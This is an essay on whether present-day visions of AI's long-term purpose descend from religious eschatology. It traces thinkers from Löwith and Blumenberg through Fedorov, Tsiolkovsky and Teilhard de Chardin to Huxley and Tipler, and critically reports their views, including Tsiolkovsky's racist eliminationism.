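# Religious eschatology and long-term visions of the purpose of AI: the lineage and the charge of bias

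## Eschatology, longtermism and what it means for one idea to descend from another

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of history, judgment, the resurrection of the dead and whatever comes after. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers, physicists and philosophers, many of them unbelievers, have written about similar subjects in connection with artificial intelligence. Some expect AI to abolish disease and death. Some fear that it will wipe out humanity, and a few would accept that outcome if the machines that replaced us were worthy successors. Others hope that AI will help to spread conscious minds through the galaxy and beyond.

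Commentators often call these expectations religious, and in doing so they tend to make two claims at once. The historical claim is that present-day visions of AI descend from older religious hopes and fears. The charge of bias is that, because of this descent, people who hold the visions neglect the living or feel too sure of where history is going. The two claims need separate evidence, since an idea can have religious origins without impairing anyone's judgment.

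The statement that AI will end death can be read in three ways. It may be a forecast, which depends on what biology and computing make possible and by when. It may be part of a moral argument that death is bad, AI could help to defeat it, and people therefore ought to build AI, perhaps faster than they do now. Or it may express a hope that the speaker inherited from a religious tradition and would have placed in any powerful technology of the time. The statements that AI will save humanity, destroy it, or fill the universe with minds can be read in the same ways. More than one reading can apply at once, and speakers often can't easily tell how much of their confidence comes from each.

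### The vocabulary

The Christian teaching that Christ will return, raise the dead and judge them is an example of eschatology. An apocalypse here means an end of the present world that reveals or completes a moral order. In the Book of Revelation the old earth passes away and a city without death or mourning takes its place.

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will give way to a perfected one, often soon and after a crisis. James Hughes (2012) includes the Oneida community among his American examples in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. Members of this nineteenth-century commune believed that the millennium had already arrived, so they gave up marriage and private property. They also arranged who should have children with whom in order to breed better people. Christians have long disagreed about when Christ will return.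 Premillennialists expect him to return before the millennium and bring it about, while postmillennialists expect him at its end, which leaves much of the work of building it to human beings.

The remaining terms are recent and secular. An existential risk, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could hold. Examples include an engineered virus that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. A longtermist donor might pay for pandemic prevention ahead of malaria nets, reasoning that far more people could live in the coming millennia than are alive today. Macrostrategy is the study of which present actions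 most affect the long-term future of civilization. A macrostrategist might study whether slowing AI development now would leave our descendants safer in a thousand years.

A person can fear human extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, without being a longtermist.

### Apocalypse and extinction

A prediction that AI will kill everybody sounds apocalyptic, and reference works often classify it that way. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, groups the hope for a technological golden age with the fear of technological annihilation. It likens the hope to postmillennialism and treats the fear as apocalyptic thinking.

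The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan thinks this is a mistake. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), he argues that the end of the world in ancient stories always carries a lesson or a verdict. It completes a moral order, and value survives in gods, in an afterlife or in a reborn creation. Human extinction would have no such meaning. The physical universe would carry on with nothing in it to care about or replace what was lost, and the only moral order we know of would end.

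Moynihan dates this second idea to the last few centuries, because people first had to abandon several older assumptions. Ancient authors could easily imagine catastrophe, but not permanent loss. Plato wrote of cataclysms that swept away earlier humanities, but within a cycle that brought humanity back. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but held that time would restore it. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham considered a possible world with no human minds in it, though they were confident that God would never make one. Even the new astronomy of the seventeenth century was somewhat reassuring, because people supposed that if the Earth was one planet among many, the others had inhabitants too, and whatever died here would grow again elsewhere.

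The reassurance broke down gradually. In the 1770s the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that our species would vanish for good along with the Earth. In the same decade the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the odds of a collision with a comet, and the naturalist Buffon used experiments to estimate how long the planet would stay habitable. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species, so nobody could still claim that animal species never die out. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills off humanity while the rest of nature carries on. In the Futures Podcast interview *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan dates worry about extinction by natural disaster to about 1750, and worry that humans might cause their own extinction to around 1900, apart from a few forerunners.

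The claim about ancient stories is hard to establish for every mythology, and the timeline behind it relies heavily on European authors. But the narrower point seems solid. People can think of extinction as final only if they believe the universe is mostly empty and indifferent, and we can date the discoveries that led to that belief.

If a badly designed AI system kills everyone and then covers the planet in machinery of no value to anybody, that is extinction, with no religious shape. If the system instead replaces us and carries the growth of mind to a higher stage, as the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin hoped some successor to present humanity would, just as many humans are gone. But their disappearance completes something, which gives the story the form of an apocalypse. The distinction between extinction and apocalypse therefore doesn't separate pessimists from optimists,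 or neatly separate believers from atheists.

Moynihan has since softened the contrast. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he still holds that extinction is a distinct and modern idea, but he grants that people who think about the ultimate fate of value are especially tempted to stretch sensible concepts until they meet religious needs. He suspects he did this in the closing pages of his own book on extinction.

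### Löwith, Blumenberg and the secularization dispute

For decades after the Second World War, German philosophers argued about what it would mean for a religious need to outlive the religion, under the heading of secularization. Sjoerd Griffioen (2020), in *Contested Modernity*, distinguishes two uses of the word. In everyday speech it means that religion declines, while in the German debate it meant that religious material changes form and continues within secular life. The secularization thesis uses the second sense, claiming that modern ideas such as progress are religious ideas with God removed.

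Its best-known advocate was Karl Löwith, author of *Meaning in History* (1949). His short paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* condenses the argument and places the transition between two works. Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) told history as the work of providence, from the creation to Charlemagne. Voltaire meant his *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756) to continue Bossuet's history from where it stopped, but he ended up refuting it by replacing God's will and reason with human will and reason. Yet on Löwith's account, history still had a single course, toward a fulfilment that would give the earlier parts their meaning.

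Löwith compared the Greeks with the Hebrew prophets to show where that shape came from. Greek historians expected the future to resemble the past, with states growing and decaying as living things do. When Carthage fell, the Roman general Scipio remarked that the same doom would one day come to Rome, and the historian Polybius thought it hard to find a more statesmanlike saying. People who saw history this way did not ask what it was for as a whole, but the prophets did, and they looked for the answer in a promised future. For Löwith, anyone today who believes that humanity is moving toward a better world is an heir of the prophets. "We are still Jews and Christians," he wrote, however little we think of ourselves that way.

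That Jews and Christians had the idea first does not show that modern thinkers got it from them, since modern thinkers could have reached it another way. Hans Blumenberg pressed this objection in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). "Secularization" once meant the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg proposed to take the metaphor literally. Anyone who says that progress is stolen eschatology should be able to identify what was stolen, show that the Church rightfully owned it, and show that someone else took it.

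He thought the argument that progress descends from eschatology failed at the start, because the two ideas differ in content. Eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside, while believers in progress extend into the future a process they can already observe within history. By the time the idea of progress took hold, Christians looked to the last day with more terror than hope, and it is hard to see how that dread could turn into confidence in steady improvement.

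Blumenberg also had a rival account of where the idea of progress came from. Astronomers had learned that observations spread over long periods yield better accuracy, which made knowledge look like a project for many generations. Critics of Aristotle justified themselves by pointing to what they had discovered since abandoning him. Writers and artists, meanwhile, were disputing whether the ancients were unsurpassable. None of these people needed a belief in the Last Judgment to conclude that some things get better. Other scholars had traced the wish for faster progress to apocalyptic hopes for a shortened end time. Blumenberg thought the wish arose because the new scientific programme was too big for one lifetime and the people working on it wanted to see results.

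Blumenberg used the concept of *reoccupation* to explain why nineteenth-century philosophers inflated the modest idea of progress into a law governing all of history. Christian theologians had offered an account of history as a whole, from creation to judgment. When that account lost its hold, the question it had answered remained, and thinkers who were in no position to answer it felt obliged to try. They used the idea of progress, and so claimed far more than the evidence could support. In reoccupation, people use a new idea to answer a question that religion had raised and left unanswered, so the new idea takes on the old one's role but not its content. Blumenberg thought this was not peculiar to modern unbelievers. Early Christian authors had done the same with Greek questions when they filled out the New Testament's vague promise of "life" with the philosophers' picture of happiness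 as contemplation.

Blumenberg thought it dangerous to believe in a final goal within history, because people who think they know the goal can feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it. Belief in endless progress gives no one grounds to do this, though it means each generation must work for a future it won't enjoy. On his view, then, it matters a great deal whether an AI visionary imagines open-ended improvement or a final goal.

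Griffioen warns against the common view that Blumenberg won outright, since readers who hold it have usually read Löwith only through Blumenberg's summary. In Griffioen's reconstruction, the quarrel went deeper than the history of one idea. Blumenberg wanted to defend human beings who make their own world, while Löwith came to think that putting humans at the centre was itself the error.

Historians of Britain and America challenge both men's accounts. In his standard history of 1920, J. B. Bury argued that the idea of progress arose as science drove back Christian theology, a view that Robert Nisbet calls a misconception in *The Idea of Progress*. In eighteenth-century Britain, the same people often believed in both. According to Agenda Bookshop's page for David Spadafora's *Idea of Progress in Eighteenth Century Britain*, the study counts thinking about religion and the millennium among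 the most widespread forms of belief in progress, along with thinking about science, education and language. Richard Price, a dissenting minister, held that providence was steering a long improvement in human affairs that would end in the millennium. The Marquis de Condorcet, a thoroughly secular French advocate of progress, named Price among the doctrine's most illustrious apostles.

According to Fletcher's (2005) summary of an article by the church historian James Moorhead, nineteenth-century American postmillennial Protestants shared much of the catastrophic outlook of premillennialists, although scholars usually picture postmillennialists as cheerful gradualists. Hughes adds that Americans used millennial readings of their country's role to make sense of its founding, its westward expansion and the Civil War.

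People like Price weaken Blumenberg's claim that belief in progress could not have grown out of eschatology, because they expected gradual, human-made improvement to end in the millennium and looked forward to all of it. They offer Löwith little support, though. Price's version still included God, and by the 1780s the idea of scientific progress was a century old, so the ministers may have borrowed it from the scientists. "Intertwined" is probably the most anyone can say about the period as a whole, and any stronger claim has to be made author by author.

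### Four grades of link

This report goes author by author and grades the strength of each connection at one of four levels, from the best evidence to the weakest.

- Documented reading or acknowledgement: the later author read the earlier one, or says so, as Voltaire had Bossuet constantly in mind while writing his *Essay*.
- A shared intermediary: someone who never opened a page of Price could still have picked up a version of his optimism from Condorcet.
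- Reoccupation of the same question: theists once took it as a fact that God had filled the cosmos with life, and now that searches have found none, Moynihan observes, some writers on AI have turned that fullness into a goal for us to achieve.
- Mere resemblance: late medieval theologians distinguished what God could do by sheer power from what God had ordained, which reminds Moynihan of the contrast between unaligned and aligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with ours, and one whose aims fit them), but he offers no evidence that any AI researcher took the idea from Ockham.

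A higher grade means better evidence of contact, not more influence or agreement. Voltaire, for example, knew Bossuet's work thoroughly and attacked it. A missing citation doesn't prove there was no contact, since few people cite what everyone around them already believes.

Resemblance deserves particular suspicion as evidence of descent, because resemblances are so easy to find in this subject. Hughes points to the quest for immortality in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and to a Buddhist text in which a coming Buddha founds a kingdom without war or want, where people live to the age of 80,000. Wherever people have died young and been badly governed, some of them have imagined a world where neither happens. When a present-day engineer imagines the same, the idea may descend from Christianity, or it may come from the ordinary human dislike of dying. Reoccupation is harder to judge, because it requires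 showing that the question itself is inherited and that people would not have asked it without the religious background. A critic can nearly always reply that the question is a natural one.

None of the grades settles whether a belief is true. Moynihan, who finds more theological echoes in the AI debate than most, still insists that AI systems may pose extreme and even existential risks. Some origins do give a reason to doubt a belief, depending on how they produced it, but showing this takes a further argument. Blumenberg retells a story from Pliny that Hippocrates invented medicine by copying the cures recorded on votive tablets in temples. Jakob Brucker, an eighteenth-century historian of philosophy, suspected that enemies of Hippocrates had made the story up to discredit him. Even if Hippocrates had copied every remedy, that would be a poor reason to reject the medicine, because a doctor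 would still have to try a remedy on a patient to learn whether it worked.

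## Nikolai Fedorov's plan to resurrect the dead, and Russian cosmism

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that the living had a duty to bring back everyone who had ever died, and that science would one day let them do it. He called this project the "common task". Tolstoy and Dostoevsky admired him, but he published none of his philosophy. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, by the historian Asif Siddiqi (2016), reports that two disciples printed 480 copies of a first volume three years after Fedorov's death and gave them away.

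### The common task

Fedorov wrote his main work, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), between the 1870s and the 1890s, according to *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023). He addressed it to both believers and unbelievers, and wanted to know why people do not treat one another as family.

Fedorov thought that death prevents people from living as brothers. Each generation pushes out the one before, and living things survive by devouring each other. The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* explains that he thought moral teaching alone could not make brothers of creatures who live this way. He considered even altruism incomplete, because one person's self-sacrifice presupposes someone else's selfishness. People would have to defeat death, both in the world around them and in their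 own bodies. Fedorov answered the objection that death is natural by saying that this counted against nature. He headed one section "Nature—This is our enemy", though he expected nature to become a friend once people had learned to govern it.

Fedorov bases the duty to resurrect the dead on a debt. Everyone received life from their parents, who received it from theirs, and so on back to the first human beings. Each of us is therefore "a son of all the deceased fathers", as he writes in a passage that the Mormon Transhumanist Association reprints in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*. He concludes that we can repay the debt in full only by giving life back. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people can owe their parents gratitude and care without owing them a resurrection, and some of the dead might not want one.

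Fedorov didn't think he had to prove that the dead would rise. He wrote that the time for disputes was ending, because words and thoughts cannot prove anything. If people treat the resurrection as a commandment instead of a dogma, it becomes a matter of morals, and doubters can join the work.

Fedorov wanted nations to begin the work by redirecting the energy they spent on war to fighting floods, droughts, earthquakes and hurricanes. Later they would build huge energy towers in the Pamir Mountains and steer the Earth through space like a ship, as Jonathan Ratcliffe describes in *Uncommon Tasks*, published in The Latecomer.

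Fedorov supposed that the particles of a dead body scatter across the Earth and out into space. To resurrect the dead, people would have to find these particles and put them back together. He suggested that vibrations could show whose they were. In an essay that Taylor Genovese quotes in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, he proposed that the particles of the dead vibrate, and that matching particles in their living relatives tremble in response, too faintly for the microphones of his day to detect. Sons would raise their fathers in this way, back to Adam, and births would cease.

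There is no such vibration. The method also faces a problem that Augustine had discussed in connection with cannibals. The same matter passes through many bodies, so two people may have an equal claim to it. Fedorov allowed that the resurrected might not look human, which helps a little but leaves it less clear what makes the rebuilt person the one who died.

Finally, the resurrected would need somewhere to live. Ratcliffe cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, although Fedorov probably had a much smaller number in mind. He accepted Malthus's warning that population would outrun food, and argued that "without possession of heavenly space the co-existence of all generations is impossible". Space travel would also help in the search for particles.

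### What he kept from the Church and what he changed

Fedorov regarded Christianity as primarily a religion of resurrection, and he took from Orthodox theology the idea of theosis, that human beings can share in the divine life. Orthodox writers also taught that matter can bear spirit, which made it easier to think of a laboratory as a place for holy work. His debt to Christian eschatology fits the highest of the four grades, documented acknowledgement, because he stated it himself.

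Fedorov disagreed with the Church about who would raise the dead. Russian has two nearly identical words, *voskresenie* and *voskreshenie*, which Medzibrodszky translates as "passive resurrection" and "active resurrection". Christians await the first, but Fedorov wanted people to carry out the second. Scholars disagree about God's role in this. Stepanova describes a resurrection without God's assistance, while Dobieszewski describes one that God accomplishes through human beings. Fedorov's own phrase, "The Creator restores the world through us", favours Dobieszewski's reading.

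Fedorov also changed the meaning of the Last Judgment. Christians have usually believed that the reign of the Antichrist and the Day of Judgment are inevitable. According to Ratcliffe, Fedorov took these prophecies as a warning, and thought they need not come true if humanity united in the common task. Similarly, in the book of Jonah, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, but the city repents and God spares it. The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, writing in 1928, called the idea that human effort could avert the Judgment "bold and dizzying" and thought no Christian had expressed it before. On this reading, Fedorov was certain about what people ought to do but not about what would happen, which makes him harder to accuse of overconfidence than a prophet who gives a date for the end.

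Fedorov fits badly into Hans Blumenberg's contrast between eschatology, where the end breaks in from outside history, and progress, which people carry forward within it. He took the resurrection of the dead, a supernatural event in Christian eschatology, and made it a task for people to accomplish through science. His programme of scientific progress did grow out of eschatology, as Karl Löwith would have expected. But while Christianity gave Fedorov the goal, his trust in science as the means was common among educated people of his century. He also didn't share the usual faith in progress. Ratcliffe notes that he thought it juvenile to pursue progress at the expense of the past. His concern was for the dead, whereas present-day longtermists worry mostly about people who do not exist yet.

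Blumenberg's warning about final goals does apply to Fedorov. Siddiqi calls the common task "distinctly totalitarian" because it fails unless everyone takes part. Fedorov hoped that love would make people long for the duty, but he had no plan for anyone who refused.

### Tsiolkovsky and the happiness of atoms

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga. In 1903 he published the mathematics showing how liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. He wrote far more about philosophy than about rocketry, and published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime, many as booklets at his own expense.

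*Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (Hagemeister 2021) explains Tsiolkovsky's doctrine that all matter is alive. In his view, an atom in a stone sleeps without dreams or any sense of time. In an animal it feels, and in a highly developed brain it becomes conscious. When a person dies, the atoms scatter and eventually join other living things, and because a sleeping atom doesn't notice the wait, its lives seem to follow one another without a break. He concluded that death is an illusion. Siddiqi thinks this largely explains why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide.

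The doctrine also gave him a selfish reason to care about every creature in the universe, since his own atoms might one day belong to any of them. He concluded that people should get rid of those who suffer, rather than relieve their suffering. Among those to be eliminated he included all animals, most plants, and human beings he considered physically or morally defective, and he compared the process to a gardener destroying weeds so that the best vegetables can grow. In 1918 he wrote that he did not wish to live the life of "the lowest races", among whom he named Black people and Indians, and that the good of every atom therefore required their extinction. A perfected humanity would fill the cosmos in their place and eventually give up its bodies to become a kind of radiation.

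Someone could accept Tsiolkovsky's claim that atoms are alive and still reject this conclusion. If atoms have an interest in their future lives, curing the sick and feeding the hungry would serve that interest just as well. His contempt for whole peoples came from the racism and eugenics of his day, and the theory of atoms only gave him an excuse for it.

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky both wanted humanity to master nature and settle space, but they disagreed about who would benefit. Fedorov cared about particular people. According to a passage in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov on Resurrection*, the common task included restoring or supplying any abilities a person lacked for work. He wanted to resurrect everyone, including murderers, though he never explained how their victims would live beside them. Tsiolkovsky was concerned with atoms, and saw a person as only their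 temporary home. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, who read his booklets avidly, objected that the immortality of matter does not satisfy someone who wants to live on as an individual. Replacing a people with a better one is a gain on Tsiolkovsky's view, but on Fedorov's it would add to the dead whom the living must bring back.

Many writers nonetheless describe Tsiolkovsky as Fedorov's pupil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* calls Fedorov Tsiolkovsky's "teacher-mentor", and Ratcliffe calls Tsiolkovsky one of Fedorov's students. The claim is based on Tsiolkovsky's posthumously published autobiography, in which he recalls that he "met" Fedorov at a library as a teenager in Moscow. Siddiqi checked the handwritten original and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" Fedorov. Tsiolkovsky implied that they never spoke, and he mentioned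 Fedorov nowhere else in his writings. He credited Jules Verne with the idea of using rockets to explore space. A journalist reported in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had learned of Fedorov's philosophy about ten years after its publication, so he may have known something of it by middle age. But this report is second-hand, and it is only weak evidence that the two men's ideas were connected rather than merely similar.

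There is better evidence that Tsiolkovsky drew on a different religious source, Theosophy, an esoteric movement that Helena Blavatsky helped to found and whose followers hoped to combine science, religion and philosophy. Kaluga was a centre of the movement. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew Theosophical writings, because he borrowed their ideas and phrases, including the ascent of part of humanity into light. If so, the most ruthless part of his vision owes more to the occult revival than to the Orthodox Church.

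### An invented tradition?

Fedorov never called himself a cosmist, and the closest Tsiolkovsky came was "biocosmist". Hagemeister argues that "Russian cosmism" is an invented tradition. In his account, late Soviet writers assembled it from thinkers who had formed no school, and nationalists later used it to define a Russian identity. One of the earliest uses of the phrase is in a 1970 Soviet encyclopedia of philosophy. The literature grew quickly only after the critic Svetlana Semenova and others took up Fedorov's cause in the late 1970s.

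Others defend the tradition. One contributor to the art journal e-flux names Fedorov as its founder and divides it into scientific and religious branches. Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, objects that Hagemeister makes cosmism too political, since its main figures had no common programme and often held opposite political views. This is a fair answer to the charge of nationalism, but also a reason to doubt that these figures formed a movement.

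Fedorov did have a minor following in the 1920s. A small circle around the poet Aleksandr Gorsky kept his ideas alive, and the Biocosmists, a short-lived group of anarchists and poets, announced after Lenin's death that they would begin a programme to resurrect him. But Siddiqi found no evidence that any of the decade's leading campaigners for space travel took inspiration from Fedorov. So Hagemeister is right that the larger cosmist grouping came later.

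### The route to Silicon Valley

Western scholars knew about Fedorov well before the Soviet Union collapsed. George Young published an introduction to him in English in 1979, Hagemeister published a German monograph, *Nikolaj Fedorov*, in 1989, and a substantial English selection of his writings appeared in 1990. There is no comparable evidence that any Western transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to go far beyond present human limits, read him before the 1990s. By then cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, already had a Western following.

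The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did the most to bring the name "cosmism" into transhumanism. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) he defines it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He says he chose the term "basically for lack of a better one", and that its earlier users held views sympathetic to his. In a brief history of the word, he dates it to the mid-1800s, more than a century too early, and quotes Wikipedia on Tsiolkovsky without mentioning Fedorov. He also notes that his friend Hugo de Garis uses "Cosmist" differently, for people who favour building AI that might succeed humanity. Giulio Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, also gets the term's origin wrong, crediting Tsiolkovsky and other Russian cosmists with introducing it around 1900.

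Goertzel traces the substance of his philosophy to science fiction and books about Buddhism that he read between the ages of six and nine. A few years later he read P. D. Ouspensky, a Russian esoteric writer from the same occult circles that Tsiolkovsky drew on. Goertzel dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born computer scientist he had discussed immortality and AI with. He says he has rarely met anyone more cosmist in attitude, but that the two never explicitly discussed cosmism. Ouspensky or Turchin could have passed Fedorov's ideas on to Goertzel, but neither is known to have done so.

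Goertzel's list of ten cosmist convictions, which Prisco mostly wrote, predicts that science will achieve most of what religions promise and resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". This is closer to the physicist Frank Tipler's resurrection by computer than to Fedorov's search for scattered particles, and it omits Fedorov's central idea, that the living have a duty to the dead. Goertzel's use of the name "cosmism" is a documented, though second-hand, acknowledgement of Tsiolkovsky, but his connection to Fedorov is only a resemblance.

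Genovese makes a bolder claim about the technology industry, arguing that Fedorov's ideas, in a form Genovese calls "dark cosmism", motivate much of present-day techno-capitalism. The examples include Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's space companies, hopes of moving minds into machines, and a start-up that sold infusions of young people's blood. The last recalls Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Bolshevik who sought rejuvenation through blood exchanges and died after one in 1928. Yet Genovese explicitly doesn't claim a direct connection between Fedorov and American capitalists. The most concrete channel Genovese offers is a series of Soviet–American exchanges at the Esalen Institute, a retreat in California, where participants traded ideas about cosmic immortality. Genovese doesn't identify anyone who carried Fedorov's ideas from there into a technology company. Rich people in many times and places have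 wanted to live longer and travel further, so these parallels alone don't show Fedorov's influence. The parallels are also imperfect, because Fedorov despised property and would have thought it monstrous to sell immortality.

The same weakness affects Émile Torres's claim, in *TESCREAL*, that the movement behind the race to build general AI has roots in "19th-century Russian Cosmism". No movement of that name existed in the nineteenth century, and the best-documented link between the AI movement and the two men later regarded as cosmism's leading figures is a title Goertzel chose in 2010.

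Some people have since adopted Fedorov deliberately. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* calls him a foundational figure for religious transhumanism. According to The Conversation's *Russian cosmism a national mythology against transhumanism*, part of the Russian elite presents cosmism as a native alternative to Western transhumanism.

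## Teilhard de Chardin, Julian Huxley and Frank Tipler: history as the growth of mind

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, is easier to connect with later writing on AI than Fedorov is. He believed that the universe had been moving toward greater consciousness since it began and would end in union with God. His superiors stopped him from teaching after his unorthodox lectures on original sin, and he spent most of the next twenty years in China, where he worked with the expedition that unearthed the fossils of Peking Man. The Church never let him publish his major philosophical works. He left his manuscripts to a friend, and the most important of them appeared the year he died.

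### From matter to the Omega Point

In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) observed that animals with more complex nervous systems have richer minds. He extended this into a law that consciousness grows throughout the universe as matter becomes more organised. He concluded that even molecules must have a faint trace of inner life, because otherwise mind would have had nothing to develop from. He also concluded that a thoroughly organised humanity would reach a higher form of consciousness than any one person has.

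The book traces this growth from matter combining into atoms, then molecules, then cells. Living things branch into many species, and in some branches brains become more complex. With human beings, life becomes able to reflect on itself. From then on, Teilhard thought, evolution worked mostly through culture and knowledge instead of changes to the body. He called the result the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, on top of the layer of living things. Because the Earth is round, people who spread across it eventually meet, and so do their ideas. He expected this pressure to draw everyone into a single system of thought, which would converge on what he called the Omega Point.

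In Teilhard's Omega, individuals remain distinct rather than dissolving into a collective mind. He argued that union makes the parts of a whole more distinct, as it does with the cells of a body, and that two people in love become more fully themselves. But people cannot love an abstraction such as "humanity", so he thought there had to be someone at the centre, who already existed, because love requires both parties to exist at the same time. Omega also had to outlast the planet. Teilhard thought secular believers in progress had no answer to death, since everything they built would vanish with the Earth.

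The argument is weakest where it concludes that Omega exists because our efforts would be futile without it. People's need for something is not evidence that it exists. The law of complexity also generalises from one planet, and even there natural selection favours complexity only when it helps creatures survive and reproduce, which is why many parasites have become simpler.

Teilhard was nevertheless sure that humanity would "infallibly" reach its goal. He conceded that a comet, a microbe or a war could in theory destroy humanity first, but claimed "higher reasons" for being certain that none would. Thought had arisen only once on Earth, and he saw no other species that could take our place. If humanity died early, the universe would have aborted its own development, which he considered absurd. People who worry about human extinction today often start from the same premise, that nothing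 might replace us, but conclude that we need to be very careful.

### The dead Moon and the old humanity

Teilhard worked out much of this during the First World War, when he was a stretcher-bearer. In early 1918 he wrote an essay, *The Great Monad*, later collected in *The Heart of Matter*, about watching the Moon rise over the trenches. At first the sight encouraged him. He thought every war so far had bound humanity more closely together, so even this one was a sign that the species was uniting. But then he thought that a united humanity would have no one else for company, and no way out. The Moon reminded him of the skull that an ascetic keeps on the table, because one day the Earth would be just as white and still, with all our bones in it.

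Teilhard wondered whether people might escape by ship and leave the Earth to perish, but he dismissed the hope of getting out alive as madness. He thought the only way out was through death, with spirit leaving the Earth as a soul leaves a body. He called a world happy if it ended that way, in ecstasy.

*The Phenomenon of Man* describes the same ending more fully. When thought has become as unified as it can be, it detaches itself from the planet and rests on God. Teilhard considered two ways this could happen, both of them an apocalypse rather than an extinction. It might come peacefully, with hunger and disease already conquered. Or evil might grow alongside good until humanity split over whether to accept Omega, and then only those who accepted would pass over. He remarked that the second was closer to traditional apocalyptic thinking.

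Moynihan quotes harsher lines that Teilhard wrote several years after that night in the trenches, comparing the new humanity to a tumour that buds off from the old, "pushing it aside and taking its place". In Teilhard's system, the people pushed aside are not lost, because the souls of the dead are already gathering in Omega and each remains a distinct person. A reader who doesn't believe in souls can't rely on this, and is left with one population displacing another, in lines that are easy to read as a willingness to sacrifice people for their successors.

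Teilhard was also ambivalent about totalitarian politics. Writing in Peking between 1938 and 1940, he called communism and National Socialism ghastly fetters that produced an ant-hill instead of brotherhood. Yet in the same passage he suggested that totalitarianism was quite near to the truth because it distorted something magnificent. He also wanted a "nobly human form of eugenics". Although he insisted that only love could unite people without crushing them, his confidence in the goal of history made him look for the good in movements that were crushing people. Blumenberg feared something close to this from anyone who claims to know where history is going.

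### What makes the scheme Christian

In his preface, Teilhard asks to be read as a scientist, not a theologian. But in the epilogue he admits that he would probably never have ventured to imagine the Omega Point if he had not found the model for it in his faith. This is documented acknowledgement, the strongest of the four grades of evidence, and it comes from an author who had good reason to play down the debt.

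Teilhard modelled Omega, the point toward which evolution climbs, on Saint Paul's promise that at the end God will be "all in all". He read the Incarnation as a biological event, in which God enters matter in the person of Christ and leads evolution from within. Christ then gathers the minds of the Earth to himself. Teilhard wanted both eschatology and progress, which Blumenberg kept apart. Evolution climbs toward Omega by its own steps, but only because Omega already exists and draws it upward.

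### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

The English edition opens with an admiring introduction by Julian Huxley (1887–1975), a biologist and the first head of UNESCO. Huxley was an unbeliever and one of the founders of the modern theory of evolution, which explains the history of life through genetics and natural selection, without any purpose behind it. He and Teilhard met in Paris in 1946 and remained friends until Teilhard died. Teilhard's essay *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (1951) carries the note "Written for Huxley".

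Huxley accepted the noosphere, the growing unity of human thought, and the idea that evolution had become conscious of itself in human beings. He could not follow Teilhard in reconciling evolution with the supernatural side of Christianity, and found it unclear whether Omega was supposed to be God. He suggested treating Omega as a new kind of organisation that we cannot yet see beyond, rather than as a final state. He also warned that biologists might find too little in the book about genetics and natural selection.

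In the 1950s Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", as Bell and Taillandier recount in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024). He used it for the belief that the human species can transcend itself "if it wishes", whereas Teilhard thought success was assured. Huxley's means were also more worldly, and included education, birth control, eugenics and a single world culture that UNESCO would help to create.

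Huxley and Teilhard reached transhumanism's main idea separately, so Huxley did not take it from a Jesuit and remove God. By Huxley's own account, he was already treating human history as a continuation of biological evolution in 1913, and he wrote his pamphlet on UNESCO's philosophy just before he met Teilhard. The two men influenced each other later. Huxley's case is some evidence that a person can arrive at the idea without Christian eschatology, but it isn't conclusive, because he grew up in a Christian culture.

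Neither Teilhard nor Huxley expected humanity's future to lie in space. Huxley thought journeys to other planets would be possible only in the remote future. Bell and Taillandier credit him with the remark that the roundness of the Earth was needed to unify humanity, but he was describing Teilhard's view. Teilhard wrote that the human body was too closely adapted to the Earth for people to settle elsewhere, and that thought would find a psychical outlet instead of a spatial one.

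### Frank Tipler's resurrection by computer

The American physicist Frank Tipler (born 1947) adopted Teilhard's term but gave it an almost entirely different meaning. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) says that he began his career as a convinced atheist and concluded from the equations that he had to believe in God and the resurrection of the dead. He regards theology as a branch of physics.

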